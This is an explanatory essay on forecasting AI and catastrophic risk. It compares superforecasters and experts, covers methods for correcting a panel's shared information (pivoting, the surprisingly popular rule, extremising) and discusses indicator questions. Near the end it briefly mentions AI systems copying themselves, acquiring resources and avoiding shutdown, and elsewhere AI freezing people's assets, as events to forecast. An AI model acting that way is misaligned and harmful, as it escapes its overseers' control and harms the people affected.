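Both forecasts imply that growth will slow. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, while reaching $46 billion by 2031 would take about 14% a year, and reaching $70 billion about 22%. At the recent rate, losses would be about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid progress. The median expert did give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid scenario. There are good reasons to expect growth to slow, such as better defences, but extrapolating the trend has been more accurate than forecasters before.

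### How forecasters did on AI progress

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 172 questions, and 38 of them now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

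| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts thought each result less likely than not, but gave it between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the results probably share a cause, the rapid improvement of large language models. If they count as one observation, they favour the experts by about 3 to 1. The right figure lies somewhere in between.

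Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. For instance, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. A general habit of underestimating technology therefore can't explain all their errors.

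The Institute also checked whether people's accuracy on these short-run questions correlated with their views on humanity's long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so readers cannot yet use the tournament to decide whether to believe the experts or the less worried superforecasters about extinction from AI.

A more recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

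Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but they were also too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

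The conclusion fits Todd's 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But his account agrees with the tournament, whose questions other people had chosen years earlier. He also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output and employment by now.

### Agreement that is too calm

Panels can agree that a danger is small because their members share a habit of expecting little change. In the tournament, a rule that predicted no change beat individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. People who forecast on such questions for years learn this habit, and it makes them more accurate on most subjects, but when a subject changes quickly, they all miss the change.

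Todd describes two versions of this error in his own forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable but underestimated progress. He also had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

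A simplified example shows how the second error produces agreement. Suppose a test score has doubled from 2% to 4% in six months and will keep doubling at that rate, reaching 32% in another eighteen months. A forecaster who instead adds two points every six months will predict 10%. If fifty forecasters reason this way, their answers will cluster around 10%, and a reader may take the small spread as a sign that they are right.

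Underestimating progress also lowers estimates of harm. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress was slow and 5% if it was rapid. Suppose everyone on a panel accepts those figures and thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. Ignoring the cases in between, their overall estimate is $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.8\%$. If the true chance of rapid progress is 60%, the estimate should be 3.4%, so the panel would report about half the risk even if it were right about the danger under both slow and rapid progress.

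Forecasters can also overestimate the harm that will follow from progress in AI. Many people who worried about the 2024 elections were right that AI would soon make convincing fakes cheap and common, but they seem to have overestimated the fakes' effect. A panel may therefore underestimate what AI can do while overestimating the harm from a particular use of it.

Forecasters can find their errors about AI progress quickly because new test scores arrive every few months. Todd says that he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Forecasters of a catastrophe do not get this kind of feedback.

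## Methods that correct a panel's forecast for shared information

An organiser can usually improve a panel's forecast by giving more weight to members who have been right before, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Some methods need no such record and instead use peer predictions, in which each forecaster estimates what the others will answer. If most members expect the others to give a higher probability than their own, their own evidence probably supports a lower probability than the evidence everyone shares.

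### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019) turned this idea into a formula, which they call pivoting, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*. In their model, all forecasters have the same shared evidence, which suggests a probability $s$. Forecaster $i$ also has private evidence, which suggests $t_i$, and gives it a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The forecast is then $f_i = (1-w)s + w\,t_i$. In a large panel, the average forecast is

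$$f = (1-w)s + w\,t$$

where $t$ is the average of what the private evidence suggests. If the private evidence is independent and unbiased, its errors cancel out and $t$ is close to the truth. The average forecast is not, because every member has mixed in the same $s$.

Forecasters know what the shared evidence suggests but have not seen their colleagues' private evidence. Their best guess about it is their own forecast, so they predict that others will answer $(1-w)s + w f_i$ on average. The mean peer prediction is therefore

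$$g = (1-w)s + w f$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $f - g = w(t - f)$, so

$$t = f + \frac{f-g}{w}$$

The organiser knows $f$ and $g$ but not $w$. Setting $w = 1$ gives $2f - g$, the minimal pivot, which makes the smallest correction the formula allows. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes $3f - 2g$, which is exact when $w = 1/2$.

Suppose news coverage of the water failure suggests a probability of 20%, the forecasters' private evidence suggests 8% on average, and they weigh the two equally. They then forecast 14% on average and expect their colleagues to say 17%. The minimal pivot gives 11% and the neutral pivot gives 8%.

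The full correction to 8% is right only for a large panel. If the coverage is as informative as one member's private evidence, ten forecasters together have eleven equally informative pieces of evidence, and the best estimate is $(20 + 10 \times 8)/11$, or about 9.1%.

Pivoting corrects the forecast much less when few panel members have private evidence. In Rilling's version of the model, only a share $p$ of the panel has such evidence, so the exact formula divides by $pw$ instead of $w$. If one forecaster in five has seen the pump logs and the rest have only the coverage, the average forecast is 18.8% and the average peer prediction is 19.9%. The minimal pivot gives 17.7% and the neutral pivot 16.6%, both about twice the right answer of 8%. To reach 8%, the organiser would have to know that $pw$ is 0.1.

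Rilling chose the neutral pivot because it is the largest correction that never does worse than the plain average in this model when the panel is large. Adding $\psi(f-g)$ to the average multiplies the average's error from shared evidence by $1 - \psi pw$. With the neutral pivot's $\psi = 2$, that factor stays between $-1$ and 1 for any $p$ and $w$. With $\psi = 3$ and $pw = 0.9$, it would be $-1.7$, so the corrected forecast would overshoot the truth by more than the plain average missed it.

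#### Tests of pivoting

Rilling tested both pivots on twelve sets of questions from earlier experiments. The table groups the sets by subject and shows how much each pivot reduced the typical error (the root mean squared error) compared with the plain average.

| Questions | Number | People in each panel | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 36 | 68–107 | 5% | 9% |
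| Prices of pictured groceries | 10 | 49 | 7% | 13% |
| How often a biased coin lands heads (three sets) | 120 | 46–125 | 8–29% | 8–30% |
| Winners of basketball games (two sets) | 120 | 48–165 | 1–2% | 1–3% |
| True-or-false style trivia (five sets) | 500 | 89–95 | 4–14% | 8–25% |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average in all twelve sets, and in eight of them it beat every other method Rilling tried. But the basketball games were the only future events, and the gains there were close to zero. The coin experiments fit the model best because the experimenters handed out the shared and private flips. The neutral pivot also did poorly in panels of about five people, where chance differences between $f$ and $g$ can be large and the formula doubles them.

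A survey about AI shows another way pivoting could go wrong. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts for the probability that digital minds, computers capable of subjective experience, will exist by 2040. The median among specialists in AI research and policy was 50%, but on average they expected it to be 32%. If we treat these as $f$ and $g$, the minimal pivot gives 68% and the neutral pivot 86%.

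*Futures with Digital Minds* offers two explanations for the gap. Participants may have thought they had information their peers lacked, in which case a correction upwards makes sense. Or the survey may have attracted people who expected digital minds soon, and the participants failed to allow for that. Their 32% could then be a fair guess about the field, and pivoting would raise an estimate that was already too high. A panel of people who chose careers in AI risk could have the same problem.

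Pivoting can also give impossible probabilities. If a panel's average forecast of a catastrophe is 2% and its members expect one another to say 5%, the minimal pivot gives $-1\%$ and the neutral pivot $-4\%$. Rilling moved such answers to the nearest possible value, here 0%. That may do little harm on a trivia question, but for a catastrophe it would turn a 2% forecast into a claim that the event cannot happen. Pivoting in log odds would give about 0.8% and 0.3%, though Rilling's proof does not cover that version.

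### The surprisingly popular rule

Pivoting needs a number from each forecaster, so it can't be used on the many threat surveys that only ask people to name a threat. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

Suppose a panel has to say which of two threats, A or B, is more serious, and A gets most of the news coverage. If A really is more serious, 90% of forecasters will name it. If B is, 70% will still name A, because most of them know only the coverage. A majority vote picks A in both cases. The forecasters roughly know these rates but not which case they are in, so on average they predict that 80% of the panel will name A. If only 70% do, then 30% have named B when 20% were expected to, and a rule that picks the answer named more often than predicted picks B.

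The prediction of 80% combines guesses from both camps. Those who name A might expect 83% to agree with them, while those who name B might expect 73% to name A. People often take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, cite a study of students asked to walk round campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed thought 61% of other students would do so, and those who refused thought 30% would. The rule allows for this difference because it needs only that each prediction lies between the two possible rates.

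Prelec and colleagues ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" gets more votes than people predicted, so the method selects it as the answer.

Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on 80 general knowledge questions. The rule also did best when dermatologists judged from pictures whether 80 skin lesions were cancerous. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, that difference was not statistically significant, probably because the participants were all experts and so varied less in what they knew.

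The experiment on art prices is closest to the problem of rare threats. Professionals and lay people guessed the prices of 90 modern artworks, and most participants knew that works worth over $30,000 are uncommon. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each member had reasonably allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted that one fact once per member. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the panel voted for it. A panel on AI could reject a real danger in the same way if everyone on it knows that most predicted disasters never happen.

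#### Tests on future events

These questions already had answers. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) instead tested the rule on forecasts of football games, American elections and basketball games. The table compares the share the rule got right with the shares for a majority vote and for the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. "Tested experts" are participants who scored well on a quiz about the subject.

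| Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | Majority of tested experts | Surprisingly popular, tested experts | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | 53.9% | 51.4% | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% | – | – | 68.2% |

Rutchick and colleagues recruited most of the basketball forecasters from online forums for fans and gamblers and treated the whole group as experts, so the table has no separate figures for basketball experts. The rule's advantages are all small enough to be luck, and it did worse than a majority vote among the football students. It did worst with self-described experts. Among the 32 participants in the election study who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got 71.8% of the races right, while a majority vote got 77.3%.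 Organizers of AI panels usually choose specialists by their work or reputation, not by a test.

An earlier football study seemed more encouraging until Lee, Danileiko and Vi, in *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, corrected a coding error. The rule had picked 170 of 256 winners, not 174, which put it slightly behind a majority vote. It picks the answer that gets more support than the group expected, however small the difference. In one game, 22% of participants backed the Cleveland Browns when the group had expected 20% to, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. If 70% of a panel of thirty name threat A when the panel expected 80% to, chance alone could explain nearly the whole gap, because it typically moves that share by about eight percentage points.

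McCoy and Prelec developed a statistical version that gives a probability for each answer instead of only a winner, which would help with near ties like these. It performed well on data from seven studies on subjects such as art prices and skin lesions.

### Extremising

Extremising moves an average forecast towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. As in Kahn's example of the forecasts of 70% and 80%, a group's forecasts together justify more confidence than any member has alone if the members have separate evidence, but not if they have the same evidence. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the best amount of extremising therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

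One way to extremise is to square the odds. This turns an average of 14% into about 2.6%, so in the water example extremising and pivoting both lower the forecast. The two methods can also move a forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the coverage still suggests 20%, but the forecasters' private evidence suggests 32%. If they weight the two equally, they forecast 26% on average and expect one another to say 23%. The two pivots raise the forecast to 29% and 32%, while squaring the odds lowers it to 11%.

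They disagree because extremising from 50% treats 50% as the forecast of someone with no evidence, which is a poor starting point for a rare threat. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, the usual rate for some kind of disaster, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Combining their evidence by Bayes' rule gives about 21%. Squaring the odds of their average gives 0.3%, which is lower than the 1% they started from. Extremising away from 1% would correctly raise the forecast, but the organiser would have to know that the forecasters had started there.

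There is also a case for extremising forecasts of rare threats towards zero. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, people's forecasts and peer predictions both drifted towards 50, perhaps because people assumed that coins are roughly fair. Minimal pivoting therefore helped most when the true chance of heads was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, where extremising should help most. If members of a threat panel also drift towards 50%, as the many answers of exactly 50% in the Lugar survey suggest, moving their average towards zero would remove some of the exaggeration. But an organiser who sees only an average of 5% cannot tell whether it understates or overstates the danger.

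Adjusting forecasts has worked well on questions that settle quickly. Atanasov (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, compared prediction markets with polls of forecasters in a two-season tournament. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and successful forecasters and recalibrated the result. The comparison does not show how much each adjustment contributed, and both weighting by success and recalibrating need past scores.

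Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, combine extremising with peer predictions so that they don't need past scores. They give more weight to forecasters whose own estimate is far from what they expect others to say, on the theory that such people know something the rest do not. They report that an extremised version of the method did better than the existing methods they compared it with. The same weighting would also favour forecasters who know their views are unusual but have no extra information.

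### Threats that nobody can score for decades

None of these corrections is safe to apply mechanically to the probability of a rare catastrophe. Pivoting can produce a probability below zero, extremising depends on a starting point that forecasters may not agree on, and the tests above cover events with far larger probabilities. An organiser could still publish the average peer prediction next to the average forecast. Readers who saw an average forecast of 14% and an average peer prediction of 17% would learn that the members thought their colleagues more worried than themselves, without having to trust a formula for the size of the correction.

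The surprisingly popular rule suits distant threats better if the aim is to rank them. Prelec and colleagues recommend it for questions that nobody can check, such as what would have happened under a different policy. They also suggest asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence", since no method can recover information that nobody on the panel has. A researcher could ask a panel which of two threats is more likely to kill a million people by 2050, given today's evidence.

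Even then, the rule relies on a better informed minority that knows it is a minority. Someone in a large group of Americans will know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but perhaps nobody knows which AI threat will matter most in 2050. In that case, the peer predictions only show what the panel's members believe about one another's views.

Forecasters also need a reason to answer carefully when their forecasts will never be scored against an outcome. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum pays people for accurate predictions of their peers' answers and for giving answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 30% name threat B and the group expected 20%, each person who named B scores $\ln(0.30/0.20)$, or about 0.41, for that answer. Those who named A score $\ln(0.70/0.80)$, or about $-0.13$. In theory, honest answers earn the most, and the organiser can pay everyone the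 same day.

Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, instead pays all forecasters for the accuracy of the group's average. An expert who expects colleagues to rely on shared evidence has a reason to exaggerate in the other direction. Suppose a panel of five is forecasting how many heads a coin will give in 100 flips. Ten earlier flips that everyone saw suggest 60, and ten that only one expert saw suggest 40. The best forecast is 50, but if the other four members all say 60, the expert has to say 10 to bring the average to 50.

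Participants in Peker's experiments shifted towards their private flips when paid this way. The scheme is of little use to a panel on catastrophes, since the organiser can't pay anyone until the outcome is known. In a panel of ten, the same expert would have to say $-40$. The individual answers would also mislead anyone who read them as honest opinions.

### Asking before evidence mixes

Organisers can avoid some of the problem by keeping forecasters' evidence separate from the start. The simplest step is to collect every answer privately before showing anyone the group's view, which also lets organisers measure how far people move afterwards. The consensus on Estimize became more accurate when users could not see one another's forecasts.

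Collecting private answers first does not remove an error that the forecasters already share. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose members began with errors in the same direction ended further from the evidence and earned less money, even after the analysis accounted for each member's own starting error. Members of these groups also gave more weight to their peers. A discussion round may therefore do the most harm when panelists share a source of error, such as a film they have all just watched, and their agreement will also look most convincing then.

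Telling forecasters only that a colleague agrees with them can also discourage them from revising. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models two experts who each receive new evidence before revising. An expert who cares about looking sound may stand by her first answer if she knows her colleague gave the same one, even when the new evidence points against it. The organiser cannot solve this by reporting only disagreements or only agreements, because when the report is a single yes or no, the expert can work out what silence means. The model's policies improve decisions more reliably when experts also earn a small reward for being right, which is hard to arrange for forecasts about 2050.

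Open questions should come before lists for a similar reason. Once forecasters have seen a list of 24 risks, an organiser can no longer find out which ones they would have thought of unaided. Asking the open question first takes only a few minutes, and forecasters can still use the list afterwards to add threats they had forgotten.

Organisers can also ask forecasters what evidence they used. If 60 people name the water failure, and 45 cite the inspector's audit, ten cite news reports and five cite pump logs or their own software tests, the organiser can see that the panel relies on a handful of sources. That would help in estimating the correlation in the effective-number formula, or in deciding how much to extremise. Self-reported sources are incomplete, though. A forecaster whose estimate rose after watching the tanker queues may sincerely cite only the audit.

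### Early indicators

An organiser can look for events in the next few years that would change a forecast for 2100, instead of correcting the forecast itself. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find such events. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and adds earlier events that would make it more or less likely, with a probability for each.

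The team interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then named events that would change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle, and interviewees stood to win $1,000 if one of the best questions came from their interview.

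Eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions were. The study's measure, the value of information, depends on how much an event would change a forecaster's mind and how likely the event is. As a rough illustration, suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 10%, gives some event a 20% chance, and would move to 30% if it happened and to 5% if it did not. Learning whether it happened would move the forecast by 8 percentage points on average. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance that would move the forecast to 90% is a poor indicator, because it would move the forecast by less than 0.2 points on average.

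The team compared 13 of its questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that settle by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The best one, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction by about 6.3%, compared with about 0.3% for the best website question. Another strong indicator was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of a country's people for more than a year.

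The interview questions also dealt more often with concrete harms from AI (20% of topics, compared with 7% on the websites) and with the problem of making AI do what people intend (20%, compared with 12%). This is some evidence that popular forecasting questions leave out things that experts worry about. However, the interviewees were mostly alarmed experts whom the team found through its funders and contacts. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

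The websites had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction, so they were an easy comparison for the interview method to beat. There were only eight judges, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. More fundamentally, the measure records how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. A question about some event would score well even if the forecasters were all wrong to see that event as a sign of danger. The team suggests that once questions begin to resolve in 2030, later research could check whether forecasters update as they said they would.

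#### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute had also looked for such indicators among people chosen because they disagreed. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

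The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because attention from policymakers and the public had increased after the release of GPT-4, so even some of this small movement did not come from the discussion. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between the groups.

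They also searched for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about what happens later. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the median forecasts were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

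The two groups differed partly because they started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Correcting for shared information cannot show which starting point is better.

Both groups agreed that one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds. The Institute thinks this is more likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence than because they would defer to the colleague. But if many forecasters update because the others have, a panel in 2030 could agree much more than this one did, even with very little new evidence.
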